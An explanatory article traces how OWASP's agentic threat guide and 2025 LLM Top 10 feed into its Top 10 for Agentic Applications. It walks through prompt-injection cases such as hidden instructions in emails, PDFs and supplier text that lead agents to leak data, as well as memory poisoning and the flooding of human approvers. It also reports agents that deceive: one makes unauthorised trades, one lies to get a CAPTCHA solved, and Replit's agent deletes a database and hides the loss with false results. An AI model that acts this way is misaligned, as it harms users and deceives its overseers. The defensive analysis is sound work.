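# How the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications descends from the 2025 agentic threats guide and the 2025 LLM Top 10

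## The three OWASP lists and how their entries can be compared

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community that publishes free guidance and tools for software security, supported by a US non-profit foundation that dates from 2004. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists, the first of which covered web applications. According to O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the first list's author wanted to give developers an accessible account of the most critical risks when few knew how to build a secure website. OWASP later applied the format to programming interfaces and, in 2023, to applications that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

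A Top 10 is meant to raise awareness and set priorities. OWASP describes its AI lists as an effort to identify and publicise the most critical risks. It does not promise that the ten entries cover every risk or that no two of them overlap, and a missing risk may have ranked eleventh. Because the list is limited to ten entries, anyone who starts from fifteen threats has to combine some or drop them.

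### The LLM Top 10

OWASP (2024) dates the first version of the LLM Top 10 to August 2023, a revision to October 2023 and the 2025 edition to 18 November 2024. OWASP developed the 2025 edition through brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from practitioners (OWASP, 2024). It ranked the risks by criticality and gave each one a definition, examples, attack scenarios and preventive measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. OWASP published a third edition in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That edition renumbered the entries, so readers need the year in an identifier such as LLM06:2025 to know which risk it refers to.

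Some entries use technical terms. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The search commonly uses embeddings, lists of numbers (vectors) that represent the meaning of a text. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users normally do not see.

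| Entry (2025 edition) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Text from a user, or text hidden in outside content, changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal, financial, health or business data, or details of a proprietary model. |
| LLM03 Supply Chain | Third-party models, data or platforms bring bias, breaches or failures into the application. |
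| LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone manipulates training, fine-tuning or embedding data to plant biases, backdoors or other weaknesses. |
| LLM05 Improper Output Handling | The application passes model output to other software without enough checking, which can let an attacker run code. |
| LLM06 Excessive Agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. |
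| LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | The system prompt becomes visible and exposes secrets that the developer put there. |
| LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in how a RAG system creates, stores or retrieves embeddings let attackers insert content or extract data. |
| LLM09 Misinformation | The model produces false but credible statements, and people rely on them. |
| LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model exhausts resources, interrupts the service or runs up costs. |

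OWASP's text for LLM10, in the last row, opens with a description of how a model produces any answer, which doesn't help distinguish the risk from normal use. The announcement of the 2025 edition is clearer. OWASP widened its earlier Denial of Service entry to include resource management and unexpected cost.

OWASP already included agentic applications in the scope of the 2025 LLM Top 10, and it expanded the Excessive Agency entry because developers were giving models more autonomy with less human oversight. That one entry had to cover most of the risks specific to agents, which helps explain why OWASP went on to write more about them.

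### From chatbot to agent

An application becomes an agent when the model plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) traces the development from consumer chatbots with little connection to anything else, to company chatbots that draw on company data through RAG, then to single agents with tools and memory, and finally to systems of several agents. Sotiropoulos co-leads the agentic Top 10, so his account is close to the thinking behind it.

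An email assistant shows what each stage adds. If a user pastes a message with hidden instructions into a plain chatbot and asks for a summary, she may get a bad summary but usually suffers no further harm.

Now suppose the developer connects the model to her mailbox through a tool. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes this case. The assistant only needs to read mail, but the extension the developer chose can also send it. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP attributes the harm to three root causes and gives a remedy for each. An extension that can only read mail removes the excessive functionality, a login with read-only scope removes the excessive permissions, and requiring the user to press "send" on every draft removes the excessive autonomy. Many agents now reach such tools through the Model Context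 Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between an agent and the servers that offer tools or data.

An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may store the attacker's instruction as though it were a fact about the user and act on it long after the email is gone. Sotiropoulos describes such an attack on Google's Gemini, in which text planted in long-term memory affected the model's behaviour weeks later.

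Credentials extend an attacker's reach. An agent acts under the user's login or under its own account, which security engineers call a non-human identity. If that account has wider rights than the person making a request, an attacker can use those rights by persuading the agent to act for him. This is the "confused deputy" problem, and it gets worse when agents hand work to each other. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, which leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then needs only to ask the weaker agent to publish or delete a private repository. Agents from different makers can exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents.

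The LLM Top 10 has something relevant to each of these steps, but no entry specifically about instructions that persist in an agent's memory or about the trust one agent places in another.

### The threats guide and the agentic Top 10

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), its working group on agents, filled the gap in two stages. It published the agentic threats guide in February 2025 and updated it to version 1.1 in December. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the updated text, is a threat model, which is a structured attempt to work out, from an attacker's point of view, what can go wrong in a system and what to do about it. OWASP considered established threat-modeling methods such as STRIDE and PASTA too rooted in traditional software vulnerabilities to use unchanged, so it started from a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent's parts, and looked for threats to those parts.

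Readers of the guide answer six questions about a system, such as whether it relies on stored memory or on several interacting agents, and each "yes" leads to a group of threats. The original version labels its threats T1 to T15. They are not a full list of what can happen to an agent, because OWASP included only threats that are new with agents and agentic variations of older ones. It referred readers to its other lists for the rest, such as LLM08:2025 for ordinary weaknesses in RAG.

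The agentic Top 10 followed in December 2025, with categories ASI01 to ASI10. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) recall that the project had already written about excessive agency but felt it had to go deeper. OWASP (2025) calls the new list a "clear starting point" that distils its wider guidance. Sotiropoulos's slides present it as a compass, built on the group's existing work and mapped to the older lists. More than 100 people from research and industry contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and a review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST evaluated the result. The LLM Top 10 remains in force and is regularly updated.

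Sotiropoulos and colleagues also write that they designed the categories to respond to real incidents, but their launch post names an incident for only six of the ten. It describes insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust without citing a case, and for identity abuse it mentions leaked credentials only in general terms. The list therefore reflects both real incidents and expectations about systems that few organisations had yet deployed at scale.

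### Matching entries across the lists

It is safer to trace an older entry into the new list by its number and edition than by its name, because OWASP's documents don't use names consistently. OWASP's press release of December 2025 mentions "Agent Behavior Hijacking", while the launch post of the same week calls ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack. The threats guide refers to LLM05:2025 by an older name, Insecure Output Handling, but the 2025 edition calls it Improper Output Handling.

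Incidents don't reliably show which entries correspond, either. The guide's update and the agentic Top 10 came out together, yet OWASP classified the same events differently in the two. In one, an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into the source code of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it to users. OWASP uses this to illustrate supply-chain attacks in the guide and tool misuse in the launch post. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a real database and produced false results that hid the loss. OWASP uses this as a supply-chain case in the guide and as the example of a rogue agent in the launch post. Similarly, OWASP uses the email attack to explain Excessive Agency in the LLM Top 10, while Sotiropoulos uses a similar attack, EchoLeak on Microsoft's Copilot, to explain Agent Goal Hijack. Each classification is defensible, because a single attack exploits several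 weaknesses before it causes damage.

The lists are also hard to compare because they count different kinds of things. Excessive Agency is a condition of a system, and OWASP defines it as a vulnerability that permits damage whatever caused the model to malfunction. T2, Tool Misuse, is an event in which an attacker manipulates an agent into abusing tools it has permission to use. Excessive Agency makes Tool Misuse more harmful, but a system may have excessive permissions that nobody exploits, and an agent with modest permissions may still misuse them.

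The comparison therefore has to rely mostly on definitions, and it matters who drew a given link. An official cross-reference is a link that an OWASP document itself states. The guide contains many of these, but they differ in strength, and none of the following three treats an agentic threat as equivalent to an LLM Top 10 entry. OWASP describes T3, Privilege Compromise, as "partially covered" by LLM06:2025. It relates T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, to LLM01:2025 and adds that the agentic threat extends the older risk. For T11, on unexpected code execution, it mentions LLM01:2025 and LLM05:2025 to explain how the agentic threat differs from them.

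An inferred match is based only on similar definitions. T15, Human Manipulation, and LLM09:2025, Misinformation, both concern people who trust what a model tells them, but OWASP doesn't name an LLM entry in its description of T15. Anyone who connects the two is making a judgement, possibly a good one, and should say so. The same applies to links inferred by combining official ones. OWASP ties both T3, Privilege Compromise, and T13, Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems, to LLM06:2025, but that doesn't make them the same threat.

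A shared security control also doesn't mean that two entries match. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 outside frameworks, including those of NIST and the EU AI Act. Two vulnerabilities mapped to the same control share a defence, but they may have little else in common, because access restrictions, for example, help against many different kinds of attack.

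Each older item can have one of four outcomes in the agentic Top 10. The outcome depends on whether the item is the main subject of a category, meaning that the category's definition describes the same way of causing harm. An item that appears only among a category's examples, consequences or recommended defences does not meet this test. For instance, Sotiropoulos recommends that organisations log everything their agents do, but this does not make missing logs the subject of a category.

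| Fate | Test |
|---|---|
| Kept | One category has the item as its main subject, and no other item from the same older list shares that place. |
| Merged | One category has the item as its main subject together with at least one other item from the same older list. |
| Divided | Two or more categories each have a distinct part of the item's definition as their main subject. |
| Left without a category | No category has the item as its main subject, even if several mention it. |

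The restriction to "the same older list" is needed because the guide and the LLM Top 10 overlap. Without it, a threat and the LLM entry it grew from would count as merged whenever both led to the same category, and hardly any entries could count as kept. The candidates for each match come from the official cross-references, and the choice between them is based on the definitions. If OWASP links a threat to four categories but only one describes how the threat causes harm, that category is its only successor.

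Version 1.1 of the guide added T16, on the abuse of protocols between agents, and T17, on supply-chain compromise. Sotiropoulos and colleagues call this version a minor update "synchronised with our Top 10", so the two additions cannot count as ancestors of the agentic categories that appeared at the same time. Adding T17 also left an inconsistency in the guide. In the introduction to the threat model, OWASP explains that it has added no supply-chain threat because LLM03:2025 already covers the subject, but T17 appears in the table a few pages later.

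## February 2025: the fifteen agentic threats and their links to the LLM Top 10

When OWASP (2024) announced its agentic initiative in December 2024, it argued that planning, tool use, reflection and memory gave software much more autonomy and so extended the scope of Excessive Agency, an entry in the LLM Top 10. The agentic threats guide, which grew out of this argument, was published on 17 February 2025. It lists fifteen threats and links only three of them to Excessive Agency.

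OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published in April, applies the February guide's threats to systems of several agents. In it, OWASP calls the February guide its "master agentic threat taxonomy".

The guide groups threats T1 to T15 under six questions, but not in numerical order. The question about agents deciding their own steps covers T6, T7 and T8. The one about stored memory covers T1 and T5, and the one about tools covers T2, T3, T4 and T11. The other three are about authentication (T9), dependence on people (T10 and T15) and interaction between agents (T12, T13 and T14).

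The table paraphrases the definitions in version 1.1 and lists the LLM Top 10 entries that OWASP names in its description of each threat. All entry numbers refer to the 2025 edition.

| Threat | Meaning | LLM entries named |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | Someone plants false or malicious data in an agent's short-term or long-term memory, which distorts its later decisions. | LLM04, LLM08 |
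| T2 Tool Misuse | Deceptive prompts lead an agent to abuse tools that it has permission to use. | LLM06, LLM03, LLM08 |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed roles or inherited permissions to do things he has no right to do. | LLM06 |
| T4 Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts the computing power, memory or outside services on which an agent depends. | LLM10 |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A plausible falsehood spreads through memory, tools or other agents and distorts decisions. | LLM09 |
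| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects an agent's goals, plans or reasoning. | LLM01 |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | An agent takes harmful or forbidden actions, sometimes by deceiving people, to reach its objective. | None |
| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor logging or opaque decisions prevent anyone from establishing what an agent did and who is accountable. | None |
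| T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user and acts under that identity. | None |
| T10 Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop | An attacker overloads the people who supervise agents, so that they approve actions without proper scrutiny. | None |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets an agent to generate or run harmful code. (RCE is remote code execution, running code on someone else's machine.) | LLM01, LLM05 |
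| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker inserts false information into the messages between agents. | LLM04, LLM08 |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates among other agents, outside normal monitoring. | LLM06 |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | A person exploits delegation and trust between agents to gain rights or disrupt their work. | None |
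| T15 Human Manipulation | An attacker uses an agent that people trust to mislead them into harmful actions. | None |

The first edition had the same threats in the same order, though OWASP has since added "Agent Identity Compromise" to the name of T9 and expanded some definitions. Teresa Tsukiji of the Japanese company SherLOCK summarised all fifteen threats in slides in July 2025, but her summary lacks three points that OWASP makes in version 1.1: misaligned behaviour (T7) can arise without malicious input, attackers can steal an agent's permanent identity in a company's systems (T9), and one compromised agent can infect others with malicious logic (T13).

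The links to the LLM Top 10 seem to have stayed the same between versions 1.0a and 1.1. *The Agentic AI Threat Landscape* (2026), an analysis based on version 1.0a by the American company Tech Jacks Solutions, lists one related LLM entry for each of the nine linked threats, and OWASP links each threat to the same entry in version 1.1. Because the analysis lists only one entry per threat, it doesn't show whether the additional links for T1, T2, T11 and T12 also stayed the same.

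### Which entries the guide links, and which it doesn't

The nine linked threats have fourteen links in total. Excessive Agency (LLM06) and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) appear most often, three times each. OWASP cites LLM06 for T2, T3 and T13 because they develop it by describing how agents can pass work to other agents, take on new roles as they go, and remain in a workflow unnoticed after an attacker has compromised them. It cites LLM08 for T1 and T2 because an agent's memory, or a source it consults through a tool, may be a vector database, the kind of store a RAG system searches. For T12 it mentions LLM08 only as a contrast.

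Two LLM entries, Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) and System Prompt Leakage (LLM07), have no link. LLM02 has none even though many of OWASP's scenarios end with stolen data. In one, a customer service agent extracts valuable customer records and emails them to the attacker. In another, an agent that manages servers writes scripts that extract secrets. OWASP classifies these scenarios by the attacker's method (T2 and T11 respectively), so the loss of data counts as a consequence.

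For some of the six threats without a link, the reason is fairly clear. Missing logs (T8) and false identities (T9) are old problems in software security, and neither is the subject of an LLM entry. T10 is an attack on one of OWASP's defences against Excessive Agency, which is to require a person to approve an agent's actions. An attacker can defeat this defence by sending the approver more requests than she can read. In the guide's example of an agent that handles expense claims, the attacker generates thousands of low-priority approval requests until the reviewers routinely approve fraudulent payments.

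Tech Jacks Solutions offers inferred matches for three of the six, linking T7 and T15 to Misinformation (LLM09) and T14 to Excessive Agency (LLM06). The matches vary in quality. T15 and LLM09 share a concern with misplaced trust. T14 depends on the trust that agents place in each other, which LLM06 doesn't address, though excessive permissions would make the damage worse. The link between T7 and LLM09 is also doubtful. In version 1.1 of the guide, OWASP distinguishes misaligned behaviour from hallucination because misaligned behaviour comes from advanced reasoning and is more than random error, though it concedes elsewhere in the guide that the two overlap somewhat.

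Tech Jacks also classifies eleven of the threats as entirely new and four as amplifications of older risks, a division it identifies as its own. This is hard to reconcile with OWASP's descriptions, because Tech Jacks counts T1, T5 and T6 as new while OWASP presents each as an extension of an LLM entry.

### How agents extend an existing risk

When OWASP links a threat to an older entry, it usually argues that the same weakness does more harm once a model has memory, tools or other agents to work with. Most of its scenarios are hypothetical, and it doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed, so each argument depends on whether the mechanism it describes is convincing.

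Poisoning is the clearest example. OWASP describes the kind covered by Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) as static, in contrast to the poisoning of a memory that the agent updates as it works. An attacker can corrupt that memory without access to the training data, perhaps just by talking to the agent. In one scenario, an attacker repeatedly gives a travel-booking agent a false pricing rule until it stores the rule in memory, registers chartered flights as free and lets him book them without paying. The damage spreads further when agents share a memory. An attacker who plants a false refund policy in a customer service system affects every agent that consults it.

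A developer can check a training set before release, but memory needs checking every time the agent writes to it. OWASP recommends scanning each proposed entry, recording its source, keeping users' sessions separate and limiting how long the agent retains sensitive information. It also recommends taking snapshots so that operators can restore an earlier state.

The two kinds of poisoning overlap more than the word "static" implies. LLM04 already includes embedding data, and an agent may keep its long-term memory in a vector database, which is why OWASP adds LLM08 to its description of T1. T1 is new in that the agent itself writes the poisoned entry during normal use and then relies on it in later sessions.

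Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data together as text and cannot reliably separate them. According to OWASP, if the model also makes plans, an attacker can introduce objectives that shift its long-term reasoning. In a scenario called gradual plan injection, the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, and the agent drifts away from its original purpose while its reasoning still looks logical.

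In the expense-claims example, hidden instructions in submitted documents make the agent prioritize fast processing over security, so it approves high-value payments without verification. If that priority persists, the attacker doesn't have to inject an instruction into each later claim.

However, some scenarios under T6 involve no lasting change. In one, an attacker tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and use several tools in sequence to send out data. This is ordinary prompt injection against a system that has tools, and the extra harm comes from what the tools can do, which Excessive Agency already covers. The claim about long-term goals applies only to agents that carry plans, memories or learned behaviour from one step or session to the next. OWASP suggests having a second model audit the agent and flag significant deviations from its goals, but this will work least well against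 gradual injection, because each step is small.

The third case, T5, begins with a hallucination, a false statement that a model generates because it sounds plausible. Misinformation (LLM09) is mainly about people who believe such statements, while in T5 the next reader is often the same agent or another one. A single agent may store the statement in memory or repeat it when it reviews its own work, and each repetition makes it look better established. With several agents, the error can spread through an automated workflow, possibly before any person has seen it. In OWASP's example, one agent misinterprets a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, and the agents after it validate the judgement and act on it.

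OWASP's illustrations don't entirely fit the name Cascading Hallucination Attacks. The transaction example begins with an accidental error and has no attacker. In all four numbered scenarios under T5, an attacker supplies the falsehood, such as a false treatment guideline for a medical agent or an unrealistic exchange rate for currency-trading agents. A model that repeats a planted falsehood isn't really hallucinating, and these scenarios are close to memory poisoning. T5 is distinctive for its amplification, which works the same way whether the original error was accidental or planted.

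T11 fits the pattern of extension less well. Under LLM05, running unchecked model output is a developer's mistake, but an agent may be given a tool specifically to run the code it writes. OWASP recommends containing this feature by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and having a person review any code with elevated privileges.

### What OWASP left out on purpose

Because the guide covers only new or changed threats, it has two notable omissions. One is the supply chain, which OWASP left to LLM03 although it acknowledges that agentic frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents, make the risk worse. OWASP promised more research into the effect of agents.

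The other is retrieval, where OWASP names three dangers that RAG brings to agents: poisoned knowledge, amplified hallucinations and indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in content the model retrieves. It regards these as general problems of language models and refers readers to LLM08 for defences, such as vector databases that enforce each user's permissions.

Neither omission means that OWASP considered the risk small. OWASP advises practitioners to take note of MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, MAESTRO sorts 39 threats into seven layers of an agent's architecture. These threats include both the poisoning of RAG knowledge bases and supply-chain compromise through frameworks. OWASP chose not to follow the method in the guide because MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning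 and application threats, and because a formal methodology can deter newcomers.

OWASP did not apply its criterion evenly, though. Unbounded Consumption (LLM10) was also an existing entry that agents make worse, but OWASP created a separate threat for it, T4, on the grounds that agents can schedule tasks and start further processes without human oversight. A compromised component is likewise more dangerous in an agent that calls tools by itself, and OWASP used that argument when it later added T17.

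Retrieval also appears in the details of threats that are not named after it. In one T2 scenario, an attacker inserts content into a vector database, and the agent later retrieves it and takes unsafe actions. In a T3 example, an attacker exploits a misconfigured agent to query a RAG database for files the attacker should not be able to see.

### Where the fifteen overlap

OWASP's fifteen threats overlap. In agent hijacking, for example, an agent takes in data that an attacker has manipulated and then carries out unintended actions. OWASP includes this attack in its definition of T2 and also describes it under T6 as a common way to manipulate an agent's goals.

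Both placements make sense because they refer to successive stages of the same attack. The injected text changes the agent's goal (T6), and the agent then pursues the new goal with its tools (T2). In one of OWASP's scenarios under T2, a prompt injection alters the agent's goal, and the agent uses a shell tool, which passes commands to the operating system, to execute a malicious command. At that point T11 arguably applies as well. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling* (Torkura, 2025) reproduced the classification under T2 in April 2025, which shows that it goes back to the first edition.

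The guide's worked example of an office assistant with access to email, files and calendars shows how much can follow from one technique. OWASP applies nine of the original threats to this assistant, and for eight of them the example starts with indirect prompt injection. The attacker uses it to:

- poison the assistant's memory (T1)
- send private data out in a calendar invitation (T2)
- replace the user's request with his own (T6)
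- steal data while the user receives a normal email summary (T7)
- take actions that nobody can trace, because the system keeps no logs (T8)
- corrupt customer records under the user's name (T9)
- run code (T11)
- replace a supplier's bank details, so that the user pays the attacker (T15).

Only the T3 example starts differently, with a misconfiguration. Sotiropoulos makes a similar distinction in his slides, listing prompt injection among the general risks of generative AI and treating tool misuse, memory poisoning and identity exploitation as novel risks of agents.

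Threats involving permissions overlap for a different reason. An attacker can gain rights through a badly configured role (T3), through a false identity (T9), or by passing a request back and forth between agents until one assumes another has approved it (T14). OWASP's scenarios don't always stay within these definitions. Under T3 it describes an attacker who creates a rogue agent with inherited credentials, which fits T13 equally well. Under T9, hidden prompts trick an agent with email privileges into sending malicious messages on a user's behalf. That scenario fits OWASP's definition of T2, because the agent abuses a tool it is allowed to use and nobody forges an identity.

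The threats to groups of agents differ mainly in who or what does the harm. T12 concerns the messages between agents, T13 a hostile agent and T14 a hostile person. But a person may deploy the hostile agent, as OWASP recognises in its description of T13. A false message that spreads from one agent to the next could also belong under T5, and one of the scenarios for T12 is a cascade of misinformation.

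T7 is a harder case because OWASP defines it in two ways within version 1.1. In the summary table, the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the longer description, attackers may cause it by exploiting prompt injection, as in the office assistant example. If an attacker has redirected the agent, T7 differs little from T6. T7 is more useful if it is reserved for agents that do harm in pursuit of the goals their owners gave them. OWASP's scenarios include a trading agent that makes unauthorised trades to meet its profit targets, and an agent that claimed to have impaired vision to get a hired person to solve a CAPTCHA. Since Tsukiji's summary of the earlier text doesn't mention the absence of malicious input, OWASP probably added that condition in the update and left the longer description unchanged.

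These overlaps arise because the fifteen names refer to different kinds of things. T1 and T12 are named for the part of a system under attack, T2 and T4 for what happens to it, T8 for a missing control, and T14 for the attacker, so a single incident can easily match several threats. This does little harm in a threat model, where a team works through the questions one by one and would rather consider the same attack twice than miss it.

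## December 2025: threats kept, merged or divided among the ten categories

Overlapping threats do little harm in a threat model, but a list of ten categories needs firmer boundaries. The agentic Top 10, which OWASP published on 9 December 2025, covers twelve of the fifteen original threats. T1, T2, T5, T6, T11 and T12 each have their own category. T3 and T9 share a category, as do T10 and T15. T7 is split between the category that covers T13 and the one that covers T10 and T15. T4, T8 and T14 have no category. ASI04, on the supply chain, corresponds to none of the fifteen threats because OWASP had left that subject out of the guide in February.

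The definitions in the table paraphrase those that Chris Hughes, a member of the list's review board, gives in his newsletter *Resilient Cyber*. OWASP built the list to map to the threats guide. It cites T2, T4 and T16 for ASI02, according to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, and T5 and T8 for ASI08, according to Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (2026). The other matches are inferences from the definitions, and OWASP's own mapping may well link more threats to a category than the definitions suggest, as it does for ASI02 and ASI08.

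| Category | Meaning | Closest threats | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker changes an agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions, for example through prompts, tool outputs, forged messages or outside data. | T6 | Inferred |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way without exceeding its permissions. | T2 | Galileo reports T2, T4 and T16 |
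| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits delegation, inherited roles or an agent's credentials to gain access and bypass controls. | T3, T9 | Inferred |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Third-party agents, tools or related components are malicious or compromised, or someone tampers with them in transit. | T17 (new in December) | Inferred |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker uses an agent's ability to write code or call tools to run harmful code. | T11 | Inferred |
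| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Someone plants false or malicious data in the information an agent stores and retrieves, which distorts its later reasoning and actions. | T1 | Inferred |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages between agents lack authentication, integrity checks or checks on their meaning, so attackers can intercept, forge or alter them. | T12, T16 (new in December) | Inferred |
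| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A single fault spreads across agents and grows into system-wide harm. | T5 | Adversa AI reports T5 and T8 |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker or a misaligned design exploits people's trust in an agent to steer their decisions or extract information. | T10, T15, part of T7 | Inferred |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A malicious or compromised agent departs from its intended function or scope and acts harmfully or deceptively. | T13, part of T7 | Inferred |

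The extra threats in the two reported cross-references contribute to the harm but are not the main subject of the category. Galileo links ASI02 to T4, Resource Overload, through runaway calls to outside services, which are a way of misusing a tool. T16 concerns protocols that connect agents to tools as well as to each other. ASI08 is probably linked to T8 because a spreading fault is harder to stop when nobody can trace it.

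### Four threats with a category of their own

ASI01 largely restates T6. Both definitions describe an attacker who redirects an agent's goals and decisions, and in both the root cause is that the agent cannot reliably tell instructions from data. The main improvement is a clearer boundary with tool misuse (T2), since OWASP's guide had put agent hijacking under both T2 and T6.

In *OWASP ASI01*, written for the monitoring company Galileo, Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey describe an insurer's claims agent that reads a PDF damage report. Hidden instructions in the file tell it to compile the last 30 days of commercial property claims and email them to an outside address. The agent does so using its normal database access and email tool. They classify the change of objective as ASI01 and the harm done with the email tool as ASI02. The incident still gets two labels, but each now refers to a different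 stage of the attack.

Bhavsar and colleagues draw seven variants of goal hijacking from OWASP's two documents. One resembles the gradual plan injection described under T6, but is delivered through a recurring calendar invitation or scheduled job, which shifts the agent's priorities a little at a time while the agent stays within its declared policies. Another spreads the manipulation over several harmless-looking messages in a conversation. Bhavsar and colleagues argue that most filters catch only direct injection and perhaps poisoned documents. The article contains no test to support this estimate, and Galileo sells a product for the remaining variants.

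Some scenarios under T6 don't fit the new definition. In Reflection Loop Trap, an attacker traps an agent in endless analysis of its own reasoning, so that it can no longer act. The attacker hasn't given the agent a new goal, and the harm is closer to Resource Overload (T4). In another scenario, an attacker manipulates how an agent learns from experience so that its decisions become less sound over time, which now looks more like memory poisoning.

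T2 keeps most of its name in ASI02, but the definition no longer requires an attacker to manipulate the agent. The definition that Hughes quotes for ASI02 requires only that an agent apply a legitimate tool "in an unsafe or unintended way", for example by deleting valuable data or calling an expensive service too often. Microsoft's summary of the list also includes "ambiguous instructions" among the causes.

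An example in Sotiropoulos's slides shows why the same safeguards can work whatever the cause. A tool accepts requests in ordinary language, for example to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker supplies input that makes the agent treat valid records as old, so the agent deletes them and emails the summary and the affected data to an outsider. A careless employee could cause the same deletion with a vague request. In both cases, the developer could have prevented the deletion by making the tool accept only specific commands and ask for approval before deleting anything.

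The wider definition therefore suits the defences but makes the category less informative about attacks. A security team that finds an ASI02 problem still has to establish whether anyone caused it deliberately. The definition also requires the agent to stay within its permissions, but Hughes lists over-privileged access to tools among OWASP's examples, so an agent may meet that condition only because someone made its permissions too broad.

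ASI05 changes little of T11's central idea, that an attacker gets an agent to run code. OWASP has added cases in which an agent installs a malicious or unverified software package or hallucinates dangerous code. Sotiropoulos also lists deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from stored data. Attackers can sometimes use this step to run commands.

One T11 scenario, in which an attacker's ambiguous commands make an email agent send out sensitive messages, no longer fits. The agent need not run any new code, so the scenario belongs more naturally to ASI02. The narrower boundary is useful because the standard defences against harmful code, such as a sandbox, would not stop an agent from sending an email it has permission to send.

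ASI06 takes in T1 and extends it from an agent's memory to any stored or retrievable context. According to Hughes, OWASP's examples include poisoned RAG stores and embeddings, and context shared by several users. Covering poisoned retrieval here reverses OWASP's decision in the guide to leave it to the LLM Top 10.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the category, helps explain the change. It identifies the core issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. On this view, it makes little difference whether the agent saved a false statement as a memory or retrieves it from a company document, because either way the statement can affect later tasks. Sotiropoulos adds that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model. Risks that used to arise in a controlled training process now arise while the agent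 is in use.

Whether input is carried forward also helps separate ASI06 from ASI01, though not completely. Bhavsar and colleagues describe a retailer's shopping assistant that reads product descriptions from suppliers. One supplier adds an instruction to tell customers that competing products have been recalled for safety reasons, and it stays in the knowledge base for weeks. Bhavsar and colleagues place the case on the boundary because the supplier has both poisoned a stored document and changed whose interests the assistant serves. A team would need to remove the document, the remedy for ASI06, and stop the assistant from treating retrieved text as instructions, the remedy for ASI01.

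One form of T1 fits awkwardly even under the wider name of ASI06. In the guide's scenario of context window exploitation, an attacker spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent does not connect them and fails to notice that he is gaining administrator rights. The attack works because the agent forgets earlier requests, and the attacker may not plant any false data. Hughes lists manipulation of the context window among the examples of ASI06, but the definition he quotes requires someone to corrupt or seed the context.

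### From spreading hallucinations to spreading faults

T5 (Cascading Hallucination Attacks) also has a single successor, ASI08, which is much broader. In the definition that Hughes quotes, the initial fault may be a hallucination, malicious input, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. According to a sentence that Adversa AI attributes to OWASP, ASI08 concerns the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin".

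The new definition resolves the mismatch between T5's name and its scenarios, in which attackers planted most of the falsehoods. It also covers failures that involve no false statement of the usual kind. In an example from Adversa AI, a pricing agent misreads a product's stock as 1,000 units instead of 1,100 and raises the price from $100 to $103. An inventory agent takes the higher price as a sign of weak demand and orders 5% less. Stock then does fall, so the pricing agent raises the price again. After ten rounds, the price has reached $298 and orders have fallen by 76%.

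Each agent in this example follows its instructions, and nobody has attacked either of them. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is a familiar feedback loop in which each agent's response strengthens the other's. Better fact-checking would catch the first misreading, but it would not help later, when the pricing agent correctly reports that stock is low.

This is why the recommended defences also change. For T5, OWASP emphasised checking agents' output against several sources and validating it a second time before anyone uses it for an important decision. For ASI08, according to Hughes, it recommends strong isolation between agents, fault-tolerant design, one-time access to tools, and human checks on output. These measures are meant to limit how far an error can spread, even if nobody has noticed it.

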